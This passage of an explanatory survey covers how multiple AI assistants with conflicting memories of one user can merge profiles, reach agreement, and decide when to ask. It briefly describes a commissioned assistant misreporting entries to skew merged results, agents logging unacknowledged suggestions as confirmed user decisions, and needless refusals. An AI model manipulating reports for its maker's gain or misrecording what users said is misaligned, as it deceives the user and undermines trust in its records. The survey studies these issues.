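| eats all of them | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The inconsistent profile of Jonas chosen by majority vote would need only three changes, but the constraint rules it out. The three original profiles then tie, so the method avoids the contradiction but doesn't select a profile.

There are at least two reasonable ways to break the tie, and they give different results. Duddy and Piggins object that counting entries exaggerates differences between linked attributes. If assistant B learned that Jonas avoids eggs and dairy, its "vegan" entry would have to change too, so the two changes should count as one. Counting this way lowers the totals to 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the merged profile lists Jonas as a vegan.

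The other way is to return to fusion. If every entry has the same independent chance of being wrong, each change that a possible Jonas requires makes him less likely by the same factor. Counting changes is then equivalent to Bayesian fusion with equally reliable sources and a prior that makes all four possibilities equally likely. A realistic prior would favour the vegetarian over the vegan, because vegetarians who eat eggs or dairy are presumably more common. If the assistants make enough mistakes, the most likely Jonas could even be one who eats everything, whom none of them described. Asking Jonas is easier than estimating the prior and the error rates.

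Belief merging usually treats its sources as equally reliable, although some extensions add weights or priorities. Equal treatment makes sense for a committee, whose members have a right to influence the result, but an assistant has no such right, and Jonas needs the merged profile to be accurate. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) assesses merging procedures by how well they select the right conclusion when there is one.

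Some merging rules go further and spread the disagreement as evenly as possible between the sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of one financial expert who expects four shares to rise and another who expects all four to fall. The merged forecast is that two will rise and two will fall, with no indication of which. If one of Mara's assistants had built its profile from her flatmate's requests on a shared tablet, an even compromise between that profile and an accurate one would mix Mara's traits and her flatmate's in equal parts.

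A source can also manipulate rules that count changes by misreporting its entries to shift the result in its favour. If the booking assistant's maker earns commission from expensive restaurants, it could gain by exaggerating Mara's taste for them. The source's usual error rate helps less when the errors are deliberate, since the maker can change them once it learns how the merging works.

Many of these difficulties arise because the assistants merge conclusions. The encyclopedia also describes Williamson's proposal to merge the underlying evidence instead. In Mara's case, the assistants would pool her lunch orders and meal logs. Each team lunch would count once, however many assistants saw it, and the records would show that she eats vegetarian lunches with colleagues and chicken at home, without anyone estimating an error rate. But the three companies would have to share their raw records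 with each other, unless they used one of the protocols that exchange only predictions.

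## Reaching agreement by exchanging predictions

The work assistant and the coach could try to settle a disagreement about Mara without sharing their records. Each would give only its estimate, such as the chance that she wants a vegetarian dinner tonight, and revise it after seeing the other's.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

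To prove this, let M be the set of situations that remain possible given everything the two people commonly know. The first person's probability for the event must be the same number p whatever they have observed within M, because otherwise that probability would not be common knowledge. Averaging this probability over M therefore gives p, and the average is also the prior probability of the event given M. The same argument gives q for the second person. They share a prior, so p and q are equal.

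Two assistants that have just exchanged their first estimates don't yet have common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that they can reach it by taking turns announcing a probability, with the other updating on each announcement. If each can have made only finitely many different observations, they converge after finitely many turns. An apparent deadlock may still end in agreement, because two assistants can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of steps and then agree. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that exchanging about 1/ε² bits is enough to bring their estimates within ε of each other with high probability, however much each assistant knows.

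Each assistant works out from the other's prediction what the other must have seen, rather than bargaining. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with coin flips, and the same numbers work for meals. Suppose Mara is equally likely to be someone who chooses vegetarian food 90% of the time or someone who chooses it 10% of the time. The work and booking assistants each saw one of two lunches, picked at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both saw her eat a vegetarian meal, so both put a 90% chance on her being the first kind of person. When the work assistant announces its 90%, the booking assistant moves to about 94%, because the announcement may be based on a second lunch. The exchange has changed their estimates even though they already agreed. Comparing records would have told them more, since the right figure is 90% if they saw the same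 lunch and 99% if they saw different ones.

### Do commercial assistants meet the assumptions?

The theorem's proof needs more than the two assumptions it states. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four others, the third to sixth in the table below, and shows that weakening any one of them can let two agents disagree. Reaching agreement by exchanging announcements also requires the agents to be honest.

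| Assumption | Mara's assistants |
|---|---|
| Both have the same prior. | Unlikely, since they may run on different models and learn from different customers. |
| Their estimates are common knowledge. | Not without a channel for exchanging them. Many memory entries don't include an estimate at all. |
| Both commonly know which prior they share. | No. A language model has no explicit prior that its maker could publish. |
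| Both commonly know that each updates by Bayes' rule. | No. Language models follow it roughly at best. |
| Both commonly know that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. | Doubtful. A model's activations can contain information that it does not report. |
| Both commonly know that each updates only on true information. | No. Profiles contain false entries. |
| Both report their estimates honestly. | Not guaranteed, especially if one maker earns commission on what Mara chooses. |

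Two assistants built on the same language model come closer to having a common prior. Even so, *TRACE* (2026) describes applying Aumann's result to debates between language models as "a modeling assumption, not a theorem".

Language models don't seem to update as the theorem requires, either. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) fitted mathematical models to 30 group deliberations for each language model it studied. Simple averaging of the other agents' opinions did not explain any language model's results. For some, the best explanation included a hidden anchor, a position that keeps pulling an agent back whatever the others say. If the coach had such an anchor, repeated exchanges would reveal it as well as what the coach had seen Mara eat.

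### Agreement without pooled knowledge

Even perfect reasoners can agree and still miss something they could have worked out together. Suppose Mara wants to join a running class. The work assistant knows which evening she is free this week, Tuesday or Thursday, and the coach knows which of those evenings the class is on. Each day is equally likely in both cases, and the two facts are independent. Whichever days they know, the work assistant and the coach each give a 50% chance that she can go. They agree at once, and neither learns anything from the other's prediction. If they had told each other the days, they would have known for certain whether she could go.

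In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give the abstract version of this example, in which each party knows one random bit and the question is whether the bits match. They credit Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis with the general point that parties can agree without having pooled what they know.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare. The running class is such a case only because the probabilities are exactly even. If the free evening and the class were each 60% likely to be on Tuesday, the work assistant would report 60% when Mara was free on Tuesday and 40% when she was free on Thursday. The coach could then work out the day from the number and answer with certainty, but the number would also reveal the calendar entry.

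But the rarity result assumes exact probabilities. If Tuesday were only 50.1% likely, the two possible reports would be 50.1% and 49.9%, and assistants that rounded to whole percentages would report 50% in either case. Real assistants' estimates are much rougher than that.

### Correcting predictors against outcomes

Another approach replaces the shared prior with shared data about what actually happened. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, consider two predictors that each give a probability for the same yes-or-no outcome in many cases. Someone first chooses a tolerance ε for the difference between two predictions, and a share α of cases that may exceed it. The procedure then runs as follows:

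1. Find the cases in which the predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if these are less than a share α of all cases.
2. Split them into two groups, one where the first predictor is higher and one where the second is.
3. In each group, compare each predictor's average with how often the outcome occurred. Select the predictor and group with the largest error, measured as the group's share of all cases times the square of the gap.
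4. Shift that predictor's probabilities throughout the group by the gap (rounded slightly), so that they are about right on average.
5. Go back to step 1 with the corrected predictor.

Suppose the work assistant and the coach have both predicted whether Mara would choose vegetarian food at 1,000 past meals, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. (All the numbers are invented.) They differ by more than ε on 200 meals, mostly dinners at home, where the work assistant gave 80% and the coach 30%. Mara chose vegetarian food at 80 of these meals, or 40%. The work assistant was off by 40 points and the coach by 10, so the procedure lowers the work assistant's predictions for these meals to 40%. The two predictions now differ by less than ε, so the procedure stops, although the coach's are still 10 points too low. Roth and colleagues emphasise that the procedure guarantees agreement but does not guarantee that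 the predictions are correct.

It also has to end. While the predictors still disagree too often, the larger of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all cases. The predictors' averages there differ by more than ε, so at least one is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting the selected error lowers that predictor's average squared error, B, by at least αε²/8, or αε²/16 after rounding. Since B can't fall below zero, the number of rounds T satisfies

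T ≤ (B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²) ≤ 32/(αε²)

With the tolerances in the example, the limit is 16,000 rounds, but the procedure needs far fewer in practice. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs with the same tolerances, on pairs of conventional models that predicted things like income or reoffending. Every run ended within seven rounds, and nearly all the disagreement disappeared. When there were more than two models, the researchers reconciled them one after another, and the order had some effect on the result's accuracy.

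### From many cases to one user

The proof doesn't cover applying this procedure to one user's stream of choices. Roth and colleagues assume that the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that neither predictor has trained on them. But Mara's tastes change, what she eats tonight depends on what she had for lunch, and the assistants' own suggestions influence what she chooses.

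She also makes too few choices. The number of cases needed is roughly proportional to

log(1/δ)/(α³ε²)

where δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Even with loose tolerances (α = ε = 0.2) and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 9,400 cases before constants and smaller factors. At three meals a day, that is more than eight years of Mara's life. This is a worst-case guide, and far fewer cases may be enough, but some questions should never produce any. Nobody should test a prediction about her nut allergy by waiting to see what happens.

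The assistants would also have to keep exchanging predictions afterwards. The correction in the example applies only when the work assistant's prediction is much higher than the coach's, so the work assistant would need the coach's prediction for each new meal.

Two companies could more realistically run the procedure across thousands of users they have in common. Their models could still disagree about an individual user. Roth and colleagues discuss this through a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom two reconciled models still disagree. They answer that a decision-maker can give such people extra attention because there are few of them, for example by asking a panel of experts or by using the prediction that favours the person. An assistant could ask the user instead.

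Agreement on probabilities doesn't always lead to better decisions, however. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that treats anyone whose predicted chance of illness is above 50%. After reconciliation, two models agree about all eight patients, but one patient's prediction has moved across the 50% line, so the hospital now makes the wrong choice for that patient. Du and colleagues add a step that also corrects the predictions for the decisions that depend on them. For Mara's assistants, 49% and 51% would be close enough to count as agreement, but one assistant would order the chicken and the other the lentils.

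### Conversations between calibrated predictors

Two assistants that learned from the same kind of data might not need to exchange predictions to reach agreement. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that several common training methods can bring separately trained models as close together as desired if their data come from the same distribution. But Mara's assistants see different parts of her life, so they can learn from each other's predictions.

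*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes how two parties can reach agreement by exchanging predictions, without a shared prior or perfect reasoning. Each day, the parties take turns predicting an outcome until their latest predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the actual outcome.

The protocol requires "conversation calibration" instead of Bayesian reasoning. For the work assistant to be calibrated, Mara must have chosen vegetarian food on 40% of the days when the coach said 30% and the work assistant then answered 40%. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers in every round. The work assistant only has to consider its own prediction and the one just before it, rather than the whole conversation.

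Given enough days, two calibrated parties agree to within ε on all but a share δ of days after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. When a calibrated party replaces a prediction p with p′, the average squared error falls by (p − p′)². Each round in which the parties differ by at least ε on at least a share δ of days therefore lowers the average squared error over all days by at least δε². That error starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds.

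Collina, Goel and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any existing predictor into a calibrated partner. Three or more assistants can reach agreement if one of them acts as a hub and calibration holds in both directions between it and each of the others.

If the parties exchange only the action they recommend, such as "order the lentils", the limit drops to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds in the same example. But an action carries less information than a probability. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with three pieces of evidence split between two agents. The agents recovered all of the evidence by exchanging exact probabilities, but when they exchanged actions, they kept repeating the first speaker's choice, which was wrong a quarter of the time, judged by the pooled evidence.

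Calibration alone doesn't solve the problem of the running class, because two assistants that always predict 50% for it are perfectly calibrated. *Collaborative Prediction* rules out such cases by requiring that whenever a predictor with both sides' information could beat a constant guess, some predictor with only one side's information can beat it too, if only slightly. Under this condition and a stronger form of calibration, the final predictions are in the long run about as accurate as those of the best predictor in a chosen set, where every predictor in the set can use the pooled information. The paper also proves that when perfect Bayesians agree, their prediction is at least as accurate as that of the best linear predictor, which adds up separate effects, whatever their shared prior. If Mara's company and her training schedule affect her choice of food separately, exchanging predictions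 can capture both effects, but it may miss an effect that appears only when the two facts are combined.

### Tests on language models

Shi and colleagues also tested the idea on GPT-5 and three smaller OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Two agents each saw half the cells of a small maze and exchanged messages about the next move for four rounds. Stating probabilities worked only slightly better than naming a move for GPT-4.1-mini, and no better for the other three models.

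The researchers then trained a small correction on 100 mazes with known solutions. It learned how often each move was right, given an agent's stated probabilities and the preceding message. For example, an agent might consistently say 85% when its evidence supports 70%, because it is overconfident and drawn towards the previous speaker's number. The correction learns from past outcomes to read that 85% as 70%. It at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds, compared with the uncorrected probabilities.

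Part of the gain came from the design of the mazes, in which the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for going up or left did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better.

Longer messages didn't help. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agents received each other's full responses instead of probabilities, they solved almost no mazes, though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze.

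No published study seems to have tested any of these procedures on assistants with profiles of the same person. Researchers can look up the correct next move in a maze, but to test Mara's assistants, the companies would have to agree on questions they can check against her behaviour, such as which dish she orders, and then record both assistants' predictions before each choice.

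## How an assistant should act when the conflict cannot be settled

Mara tells the booking assistant, "Find me somewhere for dinner on Friday." Suppose it can now read all of the other two assistants' records about her. The records show that she eats vegetarian food with colleagues and chicken or fish at home, but not who is coming on Friday. More records of past dinners wouldn't help with that, so the assistant has to decide what to do without knowing.

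| Action | What the booking assistant could do |
|---|---|
| commit | book the vegetarian restaurant |
| answer conditionally | suggest the noodle bar if colleagues are coming and the fish restaurant if not |
| ask | find out from Mara who is coming |
| check elsewhere | look for a guest list in her calendar |
| defer | wait until Thursday, when she usually confirms her plans |
| try something reversible | reserve a table that she can cancel for free |

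The choice depends partly on who has the missing information. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) distinguishes checking an outside source, which suits facts that may have changed, from asking the user, which suits questions about what they meant or how widely a preference applies. Mara can say who is coming on Friday. Elena, the nurse with contradictory records about her daughter's medicine, has already given her view, which is one of the claims in dispute. Her assistant should refer her to the paediatrician and recommend no drug in the meantime. Ethan may not know whether a fourth attempt at logging every expense would last, so he could learn more from a short trial than from being asked.

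### When a question is worth asking

An assistant should ask when the loss it expects the answer to prevent is greater than the inconvenience of the question. Suppose the booking assistant is 90% sure that the vegetarian restaurant is right for Friday. On some scale of inconvenience, a wrong booking would be a 10 for Mara and answering a question would be a 0.5. Booking without asking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. A correct answer would prevent all of it, so the assistant should ask. If the chance of error were below 5%, it should just book.

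Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule, which comes from decision theory of the 1960s:

net value of asking = Σ P(y) × max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)] − c

Here y is a possible answer, U(a) is the value to the user of action a, and c is the value lost by asking the question. Each maximum is over the available actions, so the formula compares the best action after each answer with the best action now. A question has no value if its answer can't change the action, however much uncertainty it removes. If the only restaurant with a free table serves both lentils and chicken, the assistant should book it and leave the conflict over Mara's diet unresolved.

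Dong's team had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking questions until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, but a threshold that suits guessing an animal can be too low for diagnosing a disease.

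### How a severe allergy changes the result

If a wrong booking could put Mara in hospital, the loss might be 10,000 instead of 10. A reliable answer would then be worth asking for even if the chance of error were only 0.005%. The booking assistant has no allergy entry for Mara, so it should ask about allergies before it books anything for her.

A high loss also makes errors in the answer matter more. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that as the loss grows, the best response to the same memory can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a set menu is unsuitable for Mara. Her answer about it is wrong 1% of the time, perhaps because she overlooks an ingredient, and leaving the booking to her costs 2. With a question cost of 0.5, their formula gives these results:

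| Loss if the menu is unsuitable | Best first step |
|---|---|
| below about 7 | book |
| about 7 to 1,280 | ask Mara |
| above about 1,280 | decline to book |

If the loss from harm is 10,000, booking would still carry a 0.11% chance of harm after a reassuring answer from Mara. The expected loss would be about 11, compared with 2 for leaving the booking to her. Neither answer would lead to a booking, so the assistant should skip the question and tell her that it hasn't booked. If the chance of an unsuitable menu were 1% to begin with, asking would be best again. A more accurate check, such as the kitchen's own list of ingredients, would also help. With the other figures unchanged, a check that was never wrong would be worth making however large the loss from harm.

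Wang's team built a program that applies this reasoning before an agent acts. In simulated tasks with known losses, they changed only the size of the loss, and the program checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It carried out no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the loss carried out harmful actions in 64.2% of them. In a second simulated environment, a reduced version of the program let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases and held back about 30% of safe actions.

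### Acting first and accepting corrections

Asking first makes less sense when the user can easily undo a mistake. Suppose Mara can cancel a table for free, and correcting the assistant takes her as much effort as answering a question, which is 0.5. If the assistant has a 0.1 chance of being wrong and reserves the table without asking, her expected effort is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.5 if it asks.

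Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include such corrections in their calculation. Their assistant simulates the results of asking a question and of acting and being corrected, then picks the better option. When simulated users could correct its answers, it often calculated that asking offered no advantage. In household planning tasks where its actions were final, it satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than a policy of always asking.

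Corrections only work if the user notices the mistake in time. Mara would see the wrong restaurant in her confirmation message but not the cashews in the sauce.

### TANGLE: noticing a conflict and acting on it

An assistant can't apply any of these rules to a conflict it has missed. TANGLE, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues that the examples of Greg, Ethan and Elena come from, tests whether an assistant notices a conflict and how it then acts. Its 541 instances, built around 40 invented people, consist of 193 preferences that depend on context, 121 habits that keep changing and 227 contradictions between sources. Each comes with an ordinary request that leaves out the information needed to settle the conflict.

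In one track, the model receives 8 to 11 curated memories mixed with six distractors, memories about the same part of life that don't bear on the conflict. In the other, a memory system first extracts the memories from about 65 conversations per person, spread over 10 to 18 months. Yang's team tested GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded every response from 0 to 4 on five dimensions.

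Even with curated memories, the best model averaged less than 15 points out of 20. The graders' averages were about 15 for context-dependent preferences, just under 12 for contradictory sources, and between 10 and 11 for changing habits. A test on 60 of the instances shows where the five models lost points:

| Dimension | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| notices the conflict | 3.27 | 3.02 |
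| explains its cause | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| matches its confidence to the evidence | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| asks for the missing information | 1.54 | 1.69 |
| stays faithful to the memories | about 3.1 | about 3.4 |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the other four scores from the reported totals.)

The models detected conflicts much more reliably than they adjusted their advice. The difference was largest for changing habits, where faithfulness averaged about 3.5 but confidence scored at most 1.03 and asking at most 0.69. A typical failure would be to accurately recount Ethan's three abandoned attempts to log his expenses and then advise him to log every purchase. Distractors lowered the total score slightly, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the same 60 instances.

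The second track measures how often memory systems lose the context, dates or sources that a conflict depends on. Letta preserved the full conflict during extraction in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. One invented user had tried a shared exercise app and then a log on the fridge before he settled on walking alone without tracking anything. Some systems kept only a trace of this history, and one lost it entirely. If a model receives only the last preference, it has no evidence that this preference may change too.

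When both sides of the conflict stayed in memory, the models detected and explained it about equally well whichever memory system had stored it. A better language model therefore can't make up for a memory system that has lost one side.

### A policy that chooses an action for each conflict

Yang's team also tried fixed rules. Three of them always pick a single value, even where the evidence doesn't support one: the newest entry for changing habits, the majority for context-dependent preferences, and the highest-ranked source for contradictions. The majority rule is also fragile, since 28% of the context cases were ties and 71.5% had a margin of at most one memory. Under a fourth rule the assistant always asks, and under a fifth it always gives a conditional answer. Under the last, it becomes cautious when the memories contain openly opposed wording, but this rule detected only 18.1% of the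 conflicts.

Their alternative, the Conflict-Aware Action Policy, has the model take two steps:

1. It reads the memories and the request, notes what is uncertain and what information is missing, and chooses one of the six actions listed at the start of this section. Its instructions are to pick the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm.
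2. It writes a reply that carries out the chosen action.

Nobody tells the assistant which kind of conflict it faces. For Mara's request, its note might read "diet depends on company; company unknown", and it would either ask who she will be eating with or give an answer that depends on that.

The researchers compared this policy with direct answers from three models that had the same memories. With the policy, all three models' confidence matched the evidence better. Claude Sonnet 5 also covered more of the missing information and stayed as faithful to the memories as when it answered directly. GPT-4o asked better questions and became more faithful to the memories. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less of the missing information, so its overall score barely changed.

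The models' choices help explain the difference. Sonnet 5 chose a reversible trial in 68% of the cases with changing habits and a check in 74% of the cases with contradictory sources. Gemini committed to one answer in 37% of the changing-habit cases and 40% of the contradictory-source cases. The policy gives a model better options, but the model still has to choose the one that fits the case.

### Invented people and model graders

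Every instance in TANGLE contains a conflict, and its designers removed whatever would have settled it. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an assistant would see a conflict where none exists or ask a needless question. Its memories are also tidier and much more complete than what an assistant would have about real users, because a language model wrote them as short statements and the researchers checked that together they revealed the intended pattern.

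The grading also favours asking questions. A response that asks nothing scores 0 out of 4 for asking, even if it reserves a table that Mara can cancel for free, which may be the best thing to do under the rule above. Part of the low score for asking may therefore reflect the grading scheme. Full marks do require the assistant to explain how different answers would change its advice, which is a good test of whether a question has any value.

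The two graders' totals correlated at 0.84, but they could disagree sharply. GPT-5.4 gave one answer about piano practice 11 points and Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 7, partly because Opus gave no credit for a question that missed why earlier routines had failed. Two people using the same scheme gave identical scores 59% of the time and were within one point 86% of the time. This shows that people can use the scheme fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the models grade as people would. Only GPT-5.4 graded the comparison between the new policy and direct answers.

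### Requests that clash with scattered facts

A request can be a bad idea even when none of the user's records contradict each other. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tests whether assistants notice such requests. The benchmark has 3,249 requests and 185 invented profiles with about 2,035 facts each. Whether a request makes sense depends, on average, on four of those facts. In one example, a user asks to register for an exam at 19:00, which three facts make impossible only in combination: a workshop ends at 18:10, the user has to collect identity documents from a hotel by 18:30, and the exam centre is 45 minutes away.

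About half of the requests are fine, so an assistant can't pass by refusing everything. It has to make the right decision for the right reason.

| What the model received | GPT-5.4 mini: clash / no clash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: clash / no clash |
|---|---|---|
| only the decisive facts | 76.5% / 98.0% | 92.6% / 89.9% |
| the whole profile | 55.7% / 90.9% | 71.9% / 74.3% |
| results of a keyword search | 40.3% / 91.3% | 57.2% / 77.9% |
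| results of PACEMAKER | 59.2% / 91.9% | 75.9% / 79.0% |

PACEMAKER is the researchers' own search method. It first lists up to three ways the request might go wrong and searches for each, then follows links to related facts and filters the results. This helps because an exam request shares few words with an entry about a hotel. Even so, with GPT-5.4 mini it placed all the decisive facts among its top ten results for only 12.6% of requests.

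When given the whole profile, Gemini caught more clashes than GPT-5.4 mini but handled fewer harmless requests correctly. Kim and colleagues point out that needless refusals force users into extra exchanges. Their data are also invented, and another model graded the answers, though human reviewers agreed with 93.5% of its grades in a sample.

All the facts in PACE are in one store, but Mara's are spread across assistants, so searching the booking assistant's memory would not find an allergy that only the coach has recorded.

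### The cost of asking too often

The downside of asking a question depends on when it comes and how many came before it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. Frequent questions may also make people answer carelessly. If Mara's error rate in the menu example rose from 1% to 10%, asking would be the best choice only for losses between about 10 and 114, instead of 7 and 1,280. An assistant that asks about trivial things could therefore make its important questions less useful.

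Many questions also reveal little. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to ask safe, generic questions unless they are rewarded for reducing uncertainty. "Any preferences for Friday?" takes Mara about as much effort to answer as "Are colleagues coming?" but may not give the assistant the one fact it needs.

Remembering the user's answers can reduce the burden of asking, as *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* proposes for coding assistants that repeat the same questions across sessions. It can also justify a question that isn't worthwhile for a single task. With a 3% chance of error and a loss of 10, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.3, which is less than the burden of 0.5. If the same answer would settle ten similar dinners, asking prevents an expected loss of 3. But the assistant has to store when the answer applies,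 or "yes, vegetarian" for one Friday becomes another entry without context.

The assistant also has to record whether Mara answered at all. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents and found that 86–100% of the stored proposals users had never acknowledged were recorded as confirmed information. If the booking assistant suggests making Friday dinners vegetarian from now on and Mara doesn't reply, it may save the suggestion as her decision. It would then have no reason to ask again, but the coach, which never saw the exchange, might still ask her the same question.

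## Moving and sharing profiles between assistants

If the coach could see what Mara had told the booking assistant, it would not have to ask her the same question about Friday dinners. There are three main ways to arrange this. Mara can make a one-time copy of a profile from one assistant to another. Several assistants can read from and write to a shared memory store. Or Mara can keep her records in a store she controls, which gives each assistant only the answers it needs.

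| | One-time import | Shared memory store | User-held store with narrow queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receiving assistant gets | a written list of memories, or whole past chats | any entries that match its search | the few facts its task needs |
| Who interprets it | the old assistant, when it writes the list, and then the new one | each assistant, every time it reads an entry | the program that manages the store, and then the assistant |
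| What happens to an existing entry that contradicts it | the new assistant's software decides, usually by an unpublished rule | both entries stay, or one assistant overwrites the other's | the store can keep both, with their origins |
| If Mara later corrects the original | the copy stays wrong | assistants get the correction when they next read the store | later answers use the correction |

### Importing a profile once

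To bring a profile into Claude or Gemini, the user pastes a prepared prompt into the old assistant and then pastes its reply into the new one. Bonifield reported in *Google is making it easier to import another AI's memory into Gemini* (2026) that Anthropic had updated its import tool in March 2026. Google launched its own on 26 March. Sanglaji announced in *Make the switch* (2026) that Gemini would also accept a ZIP file of past chats from another assistant.

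Google did not at first offer the transfers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It announced the UK launch on 29 April in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported a wider European rollout. Google was still promoting the transfers on 19 November in its post *ICYMI* (2026). Anthropic now offers imports on every plan, but describes them as experimental in its help page *Import and export your memory from Claude* and warns that Claude may not always take in the imported memories.

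The two companies' prompts ask for different things. Anthropic's asks for every stored memory and anything else the old assistant has learned, with the date of each entry if available. Google's prompt, which 9to5Google printed in *Gemini now lets you import chats and memory from other AI apps*, asks for a summary in five categories. It also asks for a dated quote from the user to support each entry, where possible. If Mara exported the work assistant's profile, her diet might appear like this:

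| Prompt | Likely entry |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's | the date, then "Vegetarian" |
| Google's | "The user is vegetarian", then the quote "Get me the veggie option for Thursday's team lunch, same as usual" and its date |

The quote restores the words "team lunch", which the work assistant had dropped, so the new assistant could notice that the entry is too broad. But the work assistant may be unable to find the quote if Mara has deleted the conversation, and a language model without the original words may make some up.

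Mara's nut allergy could get lost with either tool. Google's five categories are demographics, interests and preferences, relationships, dated events and plans, and instructions. An allergy doesn't clearly belong in any of them, so the coach might leave it out of its reply. Anthropic's prompt ends with a request for any other stored context, which should include the allergy. But Claude doesn't save health information by default, and Anthropic warns that Claude may drop imported personal details unrelated to work. Mara would have to check the new assistant's memory page and add the allergy if it's missing. In Claude, she would first have to turn on the setting for sensitive topics.

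Suppose she has already imported the coach's "eats chicken and fish" and now imports the work assistant's "vegetarian". Claude extracts key information from the pasted text and saves it as separate entries, which she can review. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini puts the text in a new chat and uses it to remember details for later conversations. Neither company's import instructions explain what happens when a new entry contradicts an old one. Google's only rule about overwriting concerns chat histories. If a user re-uploads an exported ZIP file, Gemini adds any new conversations and overwrites the ones it imported before.

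Importing can also make weak evidence look stronger. Neither prompt has the old assistant mark which entries are inferences, although Google's request for quotes helps. Because Mara pasted the text containing "vegetarian" herself, the new assistant may treat it as something she declared. Two assistants then hold the entry, and a program that compares them could count one lunch order as two independent reports.

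Moving whole chats lets the new assistant draw its own conclusions from the original conversations. But Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* explains that only the text of the chats moves, not images or files. If Mara logs her dinners by photographing them, the new assistant would be missing most of the evidence that she eats chicken. Even a complete history wouldn't produce the same profile, because assistants keep different details from the same conversations, as Jarin and colleagues found.

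Entries can go missing even when a profile moves between two systems from the same company. When Anthropic switched users to Claude's new memory system, it let them export their old memory until 9 September 2026 and paste back anything that seemed to be missing.

### Stores and formats that several assistants can read

MemoryPlugin, a commercial service, copies a user's saved ChatGPT memories into a store that Claude, Gemini and other assistants can also use. With a store like this, the coach could save Mara's allergy once, and the booking assistant could find it before choosing a restaurant.

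MemoryPlugin's import would not fix the conflict over her diet. Running it twice doesn't create duplicates, but it would keep both "vegetarian" and "eats chicken and fish" because they are different memories. The import also leaves the original memories in ChatGPT, so if ChatGPT later revises one, the other assistants could keep reading the old copy until the next import.

When every assistant can edit every entry in a store, one assistant can also damage another's records. The booking assistant might replace "eats chicken and fish" with "vegetarian" because it has seen only vegetarian orders. The coach would then lose an entry based on months of logged meals. When each assistant keeps its own profile, such a mistake affects only the assistant that made it.

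Assistants can connect to a shared store through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers previously had to write a separate connection for every new data source. MCP standardises how an assistant finds and reaches a memory service, but *Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) points out that it does not specify what the stored entries mean. MCP can deliver the word "vegetarian" to all three of Mara's assistants without indicating whether it allows fish, whether she said it herself, or whether it applies at home.

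A shared data format could supply some of this. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which works with technology companies on moving personal data, has developed a format for AI conversations. It covers messages, context and metadata, according to DTI's *AI & Data Portability*. DTI and Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, first released a data model for conversations. In 2024, DTI's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* set out a plan to get other services to accept such data, so that Pi's users could move to them.

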